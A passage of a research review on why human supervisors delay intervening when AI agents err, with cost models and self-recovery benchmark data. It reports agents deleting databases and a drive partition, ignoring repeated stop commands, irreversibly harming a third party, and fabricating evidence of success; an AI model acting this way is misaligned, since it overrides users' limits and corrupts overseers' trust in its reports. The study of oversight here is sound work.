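# Delayed intervention in human supervision of AI systems: why supervisors wait for self-correction and what it costs

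## What delayed intervention is, and what it is not

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as opening files, running commands or filling in web forms, until it reaches a goal that a person has set. Somebody usually remains responsible for the result. That person, the supervisor, watches the work and can step in. Delayed intervention occurs when a supervisor who could step in suspects that the system has gone wrong but waits to see whether it recovers. Sometimes it recovers and the supervisor doesn't have to correct it, but sometimes the mistake carries over into later work and takes more work to fix.

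Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a company's nightly sales report to a new database. The project has two configuration files, one for testing and one for the live service. The agent opens the test file and copies the database address from it. The developer sees the file name, checks the project notes and finds that the report should use the live file. But the agent has opened wrong files before and corrected itself unprompted, so she lets it run. Over the next three steps it writes a script, a set of automatic checks and the settings of a second program, all with the wrong address. When she interrupts, she has four things to correct instead of one.

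| Point on the timeline | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error onset | The first step at which the agent's action or the state of its work is wrong | 10:00:00: the agent takes the address from the test file |
| Detection | The supervisor suspects a problem | 10:00:10: she notices the file name |
| Diagnosis | She works out what is wrong | 10:00:40: the notes confirm it |
| Decision | She chooses whether to act | 10:00:45: she gives the agent more time |
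| Intervention | She does something that changes the agent's course | 10:04:00: she interrupts and corrects the address |
| Harm | The error has consequences outside the work in progress | Midnight, without her correction: managers receive a report full of test data |

The intervention window runs from detection to the last moment at which intervening still prevents the harm. Here it lasts almost fourteen hours, but the agent kept building on the wrong address during that time, so waiting left more work to correct. Real cases are less orderly. Harm can occur before anyone suspects a problem, and a supervisor may well interrupt the agent before diagnosing what went wrong.

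### Traces and self-recovery

The developer had some reason to hope, since agents do recover from some of their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When to Intervene?* by marking up traces. A trace records, in order, the agent's written reasoning during a run, its actions, and what each action returned, such as a web page or an error message. In one trace, an agent is filling in a search on the airline Delta's website. At step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA" there. The first sign that it has noticed the problem comes at step 5, and at step 8 it reopens the site and resumes the search.

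Self-recovery means that the agent resolves the error through its own further work, including built-in retries, with no outside help. The term covers only the local error, and the task as a whole may still fail. An agent can also recover without acknowledging the error. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that has already established which of two products meets the requirements but keeps switching between their pages. It eventually picks the right one and never mentions the loop in its output. So a supervisor cannot take silence as proof that the agent is lost. Nor does acknowledging an error repair it. In the airline search, three steps came between the acknowledgement and the repair.

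Duan and colleagues write the choice that follows an error warning as d_t = C(g, τ_t), where g is the goal, τ_t is the trace up to step t, and C is a rule that returns either Wait or Intervene. The supervisor faces the choice again each time the trace grows. In the example, the developer decided to wait at 10:00:45 and in effect decided again after each of the next three steps, whether or not she thought about it.

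### Three conditions

A case counts as delayed intervention when all of the following hold:

1. The supervisor suspected a problem.
2. The supervisor had a usable means of acting.
3. The supervisor held back in the expectation that the system would recover.

Waiting counts as delayed intervention even if the supervisor only suspects that something is wrong. A supervisor who wants to be sure before acting has often already been waiting for some time.

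*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that timely intervention depends on knowing the system, being able to observe what it does, and having control over it. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. To be usable, a means of intervention must also come with the authority to use it and enough time for it to work.

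Delayed intervention differs from other kinds of inaction in that the supervisor expects the AI to recover. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a plant operator who receives an AI system's warning that a pump needs replacing. She deliberately ignores the warning, perhaps with a spare ready, to see whether the pump keeps working. Although she is waiting and could act, this is not delayed intervention, because she is testing the warning and does not expect the AI to correct anything. Herrmann classes her refusal as an intervention because she has rejected the system's output.

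Not all waiting is delayed intervention. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents and asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervise. The developers distinguished monitoring from a stage the researchers call Wait, in which the agent runs and the developer does something else. One mentioned watching YouTube. A developer at this stage doesn't suspect a problem, so the waiting is part of delegation. It becomes delayed intervention only if the developer looks back, sees something odd and still leaves the agent alone.

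A wait can meet all three conditions without being a mistake. Someone who watched the airline search from step 3 to step 8 without intervening would have met them, and the agent did get back to the right page.

### Three other failures

From the outside, a supervisor who hesitated can look much like one who never had a chance to intervene. Delayed intervention should be distinguished from three other failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the three its own category in its taxonomy of 695 incidents.

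**Failing to notice.** In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used only one fly's data. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's, so the final figures fell within the researchers' tolerance. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked, so they had not been holding back from correcting it.

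Intervention is delayed only if the supervisor had time to intervene sooner. One coding agent in the incident records deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Even a supervisor who saw the command appear could hardly have read, understood and stopped it in that time.

A prompt stop command that fails is not a delayed intervention. In one case, a user saw an agent begin to delete her email inbox in bulk and promptly told it to stop. She repeated the command, but the agent continued until she reached her computer and ended the process there.

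The distinctions matter because each failure needs a different remedy. Better alerts help people notice a problem, an enforced pause before a destructive action gives them time to intervene, and a reliable stop control makes sure their commands take effect. A supervisor who has all three can still choose to wait. One failure can also lead to another. If the developer in the example had waited until the report went out at midnight, a brief account of the incident might record only that she acted too late, and a reader could not tell that she had had fourteen hours to act.

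### Why a slow reaction does not prove a wait

The time between detection and intervention is an unreliable measure of delayed intervention because it also includes diagnosis and decision. In the example, 230 seconds pass. The supervisor takes 30 of them to diagnose the problem and 5 to decide, and holds back for the other 195. An observer who knew only the times of detection and intervention could not separate these periods, and with a more complicated agent, diagnosis and decision might well take up most of the total.

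Diagnosis can be very slow. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to reach an answer. At 240 words a minute, that takes half an hour to read, and a supervisor watching live has to read it while the agents keep producing more. A supervisor who takes ten minutes to react to a run like this may have spent all ten trying to understand it.

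A supervisor's action can also take effect late. According to its documentation, the AI agent program OpenClaw does not interrupt a tool call already in progress when it receives a steering message. It finishes the current batch of calls and passes the message on before the model's next turn. GitHub likewise tells users of its Copilot agent that cancelling an operation abandons the remaining planned changes but lets a file write already under way finish. And if the delay is measured from error onset, because that is the moment a trace records, it includes any time the supervisor spent looking at something else. Evidence of a wait therefore has to include some sign of when the supervisor became suspicious and why they did nothing about it.

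### Approving each step, or watching with the power to interrupt

What happens when a supervisor does nothing depends on how the agent is set up. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a gate from a switch. A supervisor is a gate if the system needs their approval to act, and a switch if the system runs by default while they watch and can redirect or stop it. These arrangements are neighbouring levels on a well-known scale of automation. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the other the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the two differ in kind, even though they are close on the scale.

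The difference between approvers and watchers that matters most for delayed intervention is that work stops while an approver hesitates but continues while a watcher does. Approvers can still do something close to waiting if they allow a step they doubt and trust the agent to correct it later.

Baum and Laux also consider a person who watches and deliberately does not intervene. Where no approval is necessary, this restraint has no causal effect on the output. They argue that it still has value because the watcher *would have* prevented a defective output. That assurance depends on the watcher's readiness to act on a defect, and a habit of waiting weakens that readiness.

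Delayed intervention is also possible only when a supervisor can still act before the system's output takes effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who supervised an AI learning assistant by reading logs of its conversations with students. The student had already received the answer by the time a tutor opened the log. Such review can improve the system's later behaviour, but it gives the tutor no chance to interrupt an answer or to hold back from interrupting.

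More people now watch AI systems work instead of approving each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August 14, 2026, new sessions of the company's coding agent on Pro, Max and Team subscriptions no longer ask for approval of each action by default. An automated check blocks actions it classifies as risky. Users had been approving 97% of the individual requests, but they rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans.

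Anthropic also tested how well the old approval step worked. A research vendor put a plainly dangerous command into one approval request for each of 1,053 paid testers, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic had a product decision to justify. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat approvals as considered judgments. Some of the other 910 testers may have had doubts and approved the command anyway, while others may never have read it, and the approvals look the same in both cases.

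### Grades of intervention

People often talk as if a supervisor could either wait or pull the plug. Most tools offer a good deal in between, and it counts as intervention as soon as it changes the system's course. From mildest to strongest:

- **Ask or remark.** The developers in the study by Park and colleagues sometimes sent a further prompt while the agent carried on working. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, lets the user choose between delivering such a message to the current turn and queueing it for the next.
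- **Adjust a limit.** Herrmann uses the example of a car that parks itself. The driver can have it change direction at a greater distance from a tree, for this one manoeuvre, and leave the rest to the car.
- **Interrupt and redirect.** In Claude Code the Escape key breaks off a response so that the user can type a new instruction, as Anthropic explains in its list of shortcuts.
- **Pause and resume.** The driver halts the car while a group of small children goes past, then lets it continue.
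- **Take over for a while.** The driver parks the car herself, or the developer makes the correction by hand.
- **Roll back.** Copilot users can return a session to the state it was in before a chosen prompt.
- **Stop.** The supervisor ends the run.

Herrmann argues that an intervention should leave the system able to resume its work, which an emergency stop does not do. At 10:00:45 the developer could have typed "Which configuration file does the live report use?" This would have taken her a few seconds and still let the agent correct itself. Her wait looks sensible compared with a full stop, but it is much harder to defend when a milder intervention like this was available. However, Wang and colleagues found that many systems gave users few options between full delegation and shutdown.

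### Evidence about a state of mind

Supervisors rarely record that they saw a problem and decided to wait. Researchers have to infer that decision, and some sources give more direct evidence of it than others.

Execution traces show exactly when an agent erred and when it recovered. But the traces that Duan and colleagues collected record only the agent, and the researchers did not intervene. Such data can indicate how often waiting would have worked, but not whether or why a supervisor would have waited.

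Usage logs also record the human's actions. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) treats an intervention as an unbroken stretch of steps in which the person has control, and measures how often these stretches occur, where in the task they fall and whether the person hands control back. This shows when the person took over, but not when they first suspected a problem. The researchers therefore also analysed the participants' annotations and written answers from after the task, which give reasons, though people may tidy up their reasons in hindsight.

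In an experiment, the researcher can plant the error and so knows exactly when it begins. If participants also signal when they first suspect an error, separately from any takeover, the researcher can distinguish the time they took to notice it from the time they spent holding back. The drawback is that the task is artificial and little is at stake.

Studies of people doing their own work are more realistic than controlled experiments but give researchers less control. Park and colleagues had developers think aloud while working on their own projects in sessions of about 40 minutes, and prompted anyone who fell silent for long. One participant described reading for a bit, turning to something else, and stopping the agent when something seemed "really off". Thinking aloud comes about as close as any method to capturing what people think as they supervise, but 19 people under observation cannot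 show how common such thinking is. Faas and colleagues used weekly meetings, workshops and repeated questionnaires over three months. These methods are better for identifying lasting attitudes, such as the tutors' doubt that their interventions made any difference, than for reconstructing a single decision.

Incident reports describe real damage, but they contain the least information about what the supervisor was thinking. Wang and colleagues based their categories on observable evidence in the source reports and avoided inferring intentions or mental states. That is sound practice, but none of their twelve categories covers a person who could have stopped the agent and chose to give it more time. Incident databases also exclude, by design, every case where someone waited and the agent recovered.

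## When waiting is the better choice: the theory

Incident databases omit cases where waiting worked, so they cannot show when waiting is sensible. A short calculation can show this from three estimates: how likely the agent is to recover, how much is lost through the wait itself, and how much worse the problem gets in the meantime.

### The basic rule

Suppose that intervening now costs I, measured in minutes of work. Waiting costs w whatever happens, because the supervisor has to keep watching. With probability p the agent recovers and there is nothing more to pay. Otherwise the supervisor intervenes later, at a cost of I + D, where D is the damage that the delay has added. On average, then, the two choices cost:

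- Intervene now: I
- Wait: w + (1 − p)(I + D)

Waiting is cheaper when the second amount is smaller than the first, which happens when

p > (w + D)/(I + D).

The chance of recovery has to exceed the threshold on the right-hand side. Suppose p = 0.55, which is close to the recovery rate that Duan and colleagues measured in one set of computer tasks, and that an intervention takes 10 minutes and a wait takes 1 minute.

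| Added damage D (minutes) | Threshold for p | Average cost of waiting (minutes) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 5.5 | Wait |
| 5 | 0.40 | 7.75 | Wait |
| 10 | 0.55 | 10 | No difference |
| 100 | 0.92 | 50.5 | Intervene |

The agent is equally likely to recover in every row, and only the consequences of being wrong change. So the fact that an agent usually recovers on its own is not a sufficient reason to wait. D can also grow unevenly. In the database example, it would have grown slowly through the day and then jumped at midnight, when the report went out.

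When harm cannot be undone, D dominates the calculation. As D increases, the threshold approaches 1, and waiting is justified only if the supervisor is nearly certain of recovery. Even a 1% chance of losing 10,000 minutes of work, about four working weeks, adds 100 minutes to D, which is enough to put the case in the bottom row. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which Antigravity, a coding agent from Google, set out to clear one project's cache and deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. A supervisor of such an agent cannot count on getting the files back by spending I + D minutes later.

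The choice also depends on how long it takes to intervene, which varies with what the supervisor can do. Suppose the developer can resolve the problem with a 2-minute question instead of a 10-minute correction. With D = 5, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.86, and a wait that was sensible becomes a mistake. If the question takes no longer than the wait, waiting can never save time. The agent may answer badly, in which case she spends time on both the question and the correction.

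*RESCUE* (2026), a paper on alarms for robots, argues that whether a situation is recoverable depends on the robot's state, the interventions available and the budget left for the attempt. By the same reasoning, a wrong edit matters less to a supervisor who can roll the work back than to one who can only stop the run. *RESCUE* also separates the chance that the current attempt succeeds from the expected resources needed to finish the task, including any resets and retries. These two measures can favour different choices. If starting again takes few resources, it may be better to abandon an attempt that still has a fair chance of success.

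Supervisors also have to allow for false alarms. If there is an even chance that nothing is wrong, the chance that no intervention is needed rises from 0.55 to 0.775, and waiting remains the better choice as long as the delay would add less than 30 minutes. This kind of reasoning is older than AI agents. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The inputs include how often each one misses failures or raises false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit of right ones, and how likely a failure was beforehand.

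p is the hardest number to obtain. Dekker and Woods pointed out in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999) that an air traffic controller who always intervenes at once never finds out whether the problem would have resolved without help, and the same is true of someone supervising an AI agent. A supervisor who waits only when little is at stake learns mostly about minor errors. The 55% above is an average over many kinds of error, and the error a supervisor is facing may be far more or far less recoverable.

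### When patience should run out

The basic rule treats waiting as a single decision, but the supervisor can reconsider at every step, and each step without recovery makes it more likely that the agent cannot fix the error. Suppose, for illustration, that 55% of errors are recoverable and that each recoverable error has a 30% chance of recovering at each step. Out of 100 errors, 45 will never recover, and about 27 of the 55 recoverable ones will still be open after two steps. At that point, 27 of the 72 open errors are recoverable, or about 37%. After five steps, 9 of the 54 open errors are recoverable, or about 17%.

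In general, if r is the share of errors that are recoverable and s is the chance that such an error recovers at each step, the chance that an error is recoverable after n steps without recovery is

r(1 − s)ⁿ / [r(1 − s)ⁿ + (1 − r)].

To set a limit on waiting, the supervisor also needs to know how much time waiting and intervening take. Suppose, again for illustration, that intervening at once still takes 10 minutes, each step of waiting takes half a minute of attention, and each step adds one minute to a later correction. The last column below gives the average total time if the supervisor waits up to that many steps before intervening.

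| Steps without recovery | Chance that the error is recoverable | Chance of recovery at the next step | Average cost of this limit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 16.5% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 46% | 13.8% | 9.7 |
| 2 | 37% | 11.2% | 9.6 |
| 5 | 17% | 5.1% | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3% | 1.0% | 12.5 |

A limit of two steps saves the most time, but less than half a minute compared with intervening immediately. By five steps there is no saving, and a limit of ten loses two and a half minutes on average. The best limit would change if the assumed losses were different, and it would be zero if each step risked serious damage.

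Real recoveries are less regular than this. Duan and colleagues found that a typical recovery took two or three steps, while a few took dozens. A late recovery therefore remains possible, but that is a poor reason to keep waiting after the point when recovery was most likely.

The exception is when the supervisor knows that something ahead will expose the error. If an agent always runs a set of tests at its sixth step, five uneventful steps are weak evidence of whether it will recover, and the supervisor may be right to wait for the sixth. But the tests have to be independent of the mistake. In the database example, the agent wrote its own checks using the wrong address, so they could have passed without revealing the error.

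*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) turns the repeated decision into a software rule called CIR. At several points in a run, rather than after one fixed delay, CIR considers a recovery step called a refresh. It triggers the refresh only if a minimum delay has passed, an error is likely enough, the task is likely enough to fail without help, and the estimated benefit is large enough. At each point it compares refreshing now with never refreshing, which leaves out the option of acting one step later, often a supervisor's real alternative. A refresh can therefore look better in this comparison and still be premature, and CIR gets only one per run.

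### When one error leads to another

So far we have treated an error as a single fault that either goes away or becomes harder to fix. But one error can also cause another. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the misleading result of that edit may make its next diagnosis wrong too. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of such chains to study when a person should take over a project from an AI system, how much checking to do, and when to hand the project back.

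One classification divides incidents into two types. In a state incident, the AI gets something wrong about the project or its surroundings. In an action incident, it attempts something it is unable or not allowed to do. One recorded coding session contains both. In the action incident, the agent tried to read a script at the wrong path, although an earlier search had found the right one. In the state incident, which came later, it reported that some login setup was missing, although the source code it had inspected contained it.

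In the simulations, incidents of each type occur at the rate

λ = μ + (1 − e)H.

Here μ is a constant background rate, and H is the contribution of past incidents. Each incident raises H, and the effect fades with time. The checking effort e runs from 0 to 1 and reduces only H's contribution to the rate. This is a Hawkes process, in which events make further events more likely. Yan and colleagues chose it partly because the history of incidents improved predictions in two sets of agent records.

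The number of further incidents that an unchecked incident causes depends heavily on the strength of the knock-on effect. With the baseline settings, the formula implies that an unchecked incident eventually leads to about one more, including those caused indirectly. At half the baseline strength it leads to about a third of an incident, and at one and a half times the baseline, to about three. When a supervisor lets an error run, D must therefore include the likely cost of the errors it will cause as well as the growing cost of correcting it.

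The simulated project lasts eight units of time and is in one of two modes at any moment. In the human-directed mode, a person chooses the work and decides how carefully to check the AI's contributions. In the autonomous mode, a fixed AI policy does the work with almost no checking. The overall score rewards progress and final quality. It deducts a fixed 3.25 per unit of time in the human-directed mode, a fixed 1.5 per unit in the autonomous mode, and 0.2 for each handover, along with a penalty for instability.

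The supervisor in this model sets the urgency of a handover but cannot choose its exact moment. Even at the greatest urgency, the switch takes a quarter of a time unit on average. Yan and colleagues therefore say that the model describes how to allocate supervision over a project, and that a critical incident may require an immediate override that the model does not cover.

They trained a policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error), giving it a fading record of when past incidents had occurred, and tested it on 4,096 simulated runs from each starting mode. When the AI began in control, the learned policy scored −93.6, against −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the human began in control, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for a human who never delegated. A version given the number of past incidents but not the fading record scored −97.2 from the human start, which was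 worse than never delegating. In these simulations, then, knowing when past incidents had occurred helped in deciding who should be in control.

Yan and colleagues then varied the costs and the strength of the knock-on effect, and trained a new policy for each setting. The table shows the share of the project that the human directed.

| Setting | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
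|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| Knock-on effect at half strength | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Knock-on effect at 1.5 times strength | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Fixed cost of human direction 25% lower | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Fixed cost of human direction 25% higher | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| Handover fee halved | 45.4% | 58.1% |
| Handover fee doubled | 43.0% | 82.5% |

The best policy found leaves the AI almost entirely alone when errors rarely cause other errors, and has the human direct most of the project when they often do. The cost of human time matters about as much. In runs from the AI start, raising this cost from 25% below the baseline to 25% above increased the average number of incidents per run from 5.1 to 6.2, and the share of runs with a burst of at least three incidents within one unit of time from 37% to 57%. Incidents increased because preventing some of them was no longer worth the cost.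 The absolute differences are small partly because the model includes a background rate of 4.8 incidents per run that checking cannot reduce.

A higher handover fee made both sides more likely to keep whatever they started with, so the human's share fell slightly when the AI started and rose sharply when the human started. The basic rule has a similar implication. When taking over is burdensome, I is large, so the threshold for p falls and a supervisor has more reason to leave the agent alone. A tool that makes takeover awkward can therefore cause long waits even when no one is careless.

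Yan and colleagues also correct the basic rule, under which the matter ends as soon as the agent recovers. They point out that a recent cluster of incidents can justify continued checking even after the quality of the project has recovered, because the raised risk takes time to fade. In their model, a supervisor who has just watched an agent recover from two errors on its own has reason to keep checking for a while rather than relax.

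None of these figures describes real supervisors. Yan and colleagues assumed that checking weakens the knock-on effect, so it is unsurprising that a stronger effect called for more human control. Earlier studies lend the assumption some support, since they found that outside feedback helped models repair code, but Yan and colleagues did not measure how much a supervisor's checking reduces later errors. Their margins of error also leave out differences between training runs. Some results were uneven. For example, when the knock-on effect was strong, final quality was slightly higher when human time was more expensive, despite more incidents.

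Delayed intervention depends most on the assumption that the supervisor learns of every incident in time. Yan and colleagues say that with detection delays, the supervisor would have to act on the incidents detected so far, perhaps with an estimate of those still undetected. Incidents could accumulate before a takeover, which might make continuous supervision more valuable than reacting. The effect on the best policy would depend on the cost of supervision and on how long the delay is compared with how long an incident's effects last. They leave a model with detection delays to future work.

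Waiting to act on an error exposes a project to much the same risk as noticing it late, because a ten-minute delay gives the error as long to spread in either case. But a supervisor who has noticed the error can cut the wait short, provided she keeps watching for signs of recovery.

### The habit of letting people correct themselves

People may also wait for reasons that have little to do with weighing the consequences. In conversation, listeners routinely leave speakers room to correct themselves. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks studied this in a large collection of recorded everyday talk. They call any effort to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding *repair* rather than *correction*, because people also search for words and rephrase sentences that contain no mistake.

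A speaker can begin a repair while still talking or in the brief gap that follows. The listener's main opportunity is the next turn, and the speaker has another chance in the turn after that. Nearly all repairs begin within these three turns. Listeners usually let the speaker finish before starting a repair, and they often wait slightly longer. In three of the recorded examples, this extra wait lasted between half a second and two seconds.

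When listeners do speak up, they usually point out the problem and leave the speaker to fix it. In one recording, three children are playing tag in the water, and Steven counts aloud "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan waits until he has finished, then repeats the numbers as a question, and he says them again. Nancy then asks "Eleven?", and he changes it to seven. Neither girl told him the right number, though both evidently knew it.

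Schegloff and colleagues use "preference" for a pattern in how conversation is organised, and they say explicitly that they do not mean the participants' motives, so it would be misleading to call this simply courtesy. Moerman (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus*, found a closely matching pattern outside English, in conversations in three Tai dialects.

Under the basic rule, the habit of waiting briefly makes sense in conversation. Speakers usually correct themselves quickly, so p is high. A second of silence does almost no harm, and a wrong word does little damage in that second, so w and D are small. People often take outright correction as disagreement, which makes I noticeable.

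The case for waiting is weaker with an agent than with a speaker. A speaker who finishes a turn gives the listener an opening, and the conversation doesn't move far while the listener hesitates. An agent that needs no approval goes on to its next action, and its actions may also be harder to undo than words. Wang and colleagues raise this difference and describe an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while exploring a booking system. Someone asked it to undo the change, much as a listener prompts a speaker, and it said it could not restore the person's place. The person who lost the place had no part in the exchange, so a supervisor who counted only her own time would have left the main harm out of D.

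Schegloff and colleagues also noticed an apparent exception in talk between parents and children, where adults seem to correct more freely. The same may apply to anyone who is not yet competent in some domain. They suggested that ordinary conversation depends on people being able to monitor and correct themselves, and that outright correction is a way of dealing with those who are still learning to. They offered this tentatively, based on casual observation and a limited amount of recorded material. Even so, it gives supervisors a reason to ask whether an agent has shown that it notices the kind of mistake it is making. If it hasn't, they lack the usual reason to wait.

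Part of the conversational pattern does apply to supervising agents. Listeners wait only a moment before saying something, so the pattern doesn't justify watching in silence while an agent takes step after step. The developer's question about the configuration file would have shown the agent where to look, just as "Eleven?" does for a speaker.

The conversational studies cannot show whether supervisors treat agents as they treat speakers. An experiment could test this by varying how much damage an error could do while keeping the error and the agent's record the same. Supervisors who weigh the consequences of waiting should wait less when the potential damage is greater, while those following a habit from conversation should wait about as long in either case.

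## How often AI agents correct themselves: evidence from execution records

The 55% used for p in the basic rule comes from ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 agent traces that Duan and colleagues released in October 2026. They found 1,403 errors in the traces, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without help.

In 986 of the traces, an agent uses a desktop computer's mouse and keyboard to browse the web, edit documents and spreadsheets, or move work between applications. These agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. The other 273 traces come from SeeAct, a web-browsing agent running on GPT-5.

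For each error, the annotators recorded where it began, where the agent first showed that it had noticed, where it recovered, and what observable state would count as recovery. Two language models labelled every trace separately, and three researchers then checked every label. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole trace and discussed it until they agreed. They could see the models' labels while checking, which may have influenced their judgment.

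The way errors are counted affects the results. Repeated failed attempts to fix an error are counted as part of that error, but an error that returns after a recovery is counted as a new one. An agent that twice opens the wrong file and twice backs out therefore counts as having recovered from two errors.

### Recovery rates and times

Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8%) and from 66 of 201 in web tasks (32.8%). The web tasks also used a different model and a different agent program, so the gap doesn't show that errors are harder to recover from on websites. The web traces also had no screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence for judging whether a page had returned to the right state.

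The three desktop models differed considerably. The last column of this table follows from the counts that Duan and colleagues give.

| Model | Traces | Errors | Share recovered | Unrecovered errors per 100 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |

Kimi K2.5 recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unresolved, because it made fewer errors overall. A high recovery rate therefore doesn't mean a model needs less supervision. On the tasks where all three models made errors, the recovery rates were 43.8%, 64.4% and 52.7%, in the order of the table.

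Experience with one model's self-correction is also a poor guide to another's. Duan and colleagues compared three models on the same tasks. In 52.9% of the tasks where at least one model recovered from all its errors, only one did.

The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, and the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. These medians cover only errors that agents recovered from, so they don't mean that agents recover from half of all errors within two or three steps.

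Recovery took longer in coding than in desktop work, where two or three steps were typical. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by coding agents, mostly on models from 2025. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed attempts a median of 12. A supervisor might reasonably allow a coding agent more steps than a desktop agent, but an attempt that has reached 12 looks much more like the failures.

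### Noticing an error and fixing it

In 553 of the 725 recoveries in ReInBench, there was some visible sign that the agent had noticed the error. The sign typically appeared about one step after the error. The time from noticing an error to fixing it varied more. In desktop tasks, once agents had visibly noticed an error, they recovered within two steps in 73.3% of cases and took longer in the rest.

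These timings again come only from errors that agents later fixed, so they can't show how often an agent notices an error and fails to fix it. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) provide some evidence in *SecondChance*. They collected errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, restored each task to its state just after the error, and had 12 models continue. In one type of error, an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line and the system reports success.

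The researchers had confirmed that 18 of the customer-service cases could be fixed. Even when they gave the models a repair plan for these cases, some models described the error to the user without repairing it. The model gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of its runs and corrected none. Qwen3-4B acknowledged it in 67% and corrected 17%. A supervisor should still check whether an agent has corrected an error it acknowledges.

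An agent's response to an error signal is more informative than the signal itself. Zhao and colleagues found that error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed coding runs (74% and 72%). But in 92% of successful runs the agent responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs.

### Why one recovery is weak reassurance

Among the 727 ReInBench traces that contained errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of cases when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. These results suggest that seeing an agent correct itself is weak evidence that the run is back on track, though it may reassure a supervisor.

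A single uncorrected error can make a task fail, even if the agent corrects all the others. After seeing one recovery, the supervisor can't tell whether the run belongs to the 60.0% group or the 18.0% group. The comparison doesn't show that partial recovery is useless, because only traces with at least two errors can fall into the partial group, and those tasks may have been harder from the start.

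*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested AI models on business spreadsheet work. In financial-modelling tasks where it hit an error, MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error 47% of the time but produced a fully correct result 9% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 50% and 45%. Someone watching for corrections would have seen them about equally often from both models, despite the large difference in how often the final result was correct.

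An agent can complete a task without correcting its error. In a set of simulated personal apps, one of the environments Dokme and colleagues used, 84 runs passed the task's tests, but 40 of those still contained the original error, including cases with a duplicate payment. The agent's own account may be no more reliable than the tests. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed coding runs.

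### Repeated errors of the same type

The developer in the database example let her agent continue because it had opened wrong files before and corrected itself. Duan and colleagues tested this reasoning on 613 pairs of errors in which the agent had recovered from the first error before the second began. Agents recovered from the second error in 76.0% of cases when both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and in 47.5% when the types differed. Where agents recovered from both errors, the second recovery took no more steps than the first in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of different-type pairs.

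Duan and colleagues suggest that an agent may reuse what it learned from the first recovery. The data are equally consistent with some types of error being easier to fix. An agent that recovers from two misplaced clicks might have handled the second just as well without having recovered from the first. To test for learning, researchers would need to compare the same error in runs with and without the earlier recovery.

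The counting method also complicates the comparison. Duan and colleagues paired each recovered error with every later one of the same type in the run, so a run with four such errors contributes six pairs. A few repetitive runs could therefore supply a large share of the pairs. Because ties count as "no more steps", chance alone would put the speed figure above 50%.

The cause may not matter much to a supervisor. The developer had some reason for optimism because the agent had recovered from errors of the same type before. If it had recovered only from typing errors, for example, she would have had little basis for predicting whether it would recover from using the wrong file.

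### Newer models and harder errors

All the models in ReInBench are older than the leading models of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered far more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models might do better still. Studies of newer models report very different recovery rates, depending on which errors they count.

*LH-Bench* (2026) counted 590 errors that three commercial coding agents made while turning designs into working websites. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) took long desktop tasks that agents had failed and restarted each agent from a point at or after the error that caused the failure.

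| Study | Models | Errors counted | Recovery without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, desktop tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 | All errors identified in ordinary runs | 54.8% |
| *LH-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Errors in ordinary runs, mostly failed tool calls | 70.3% |
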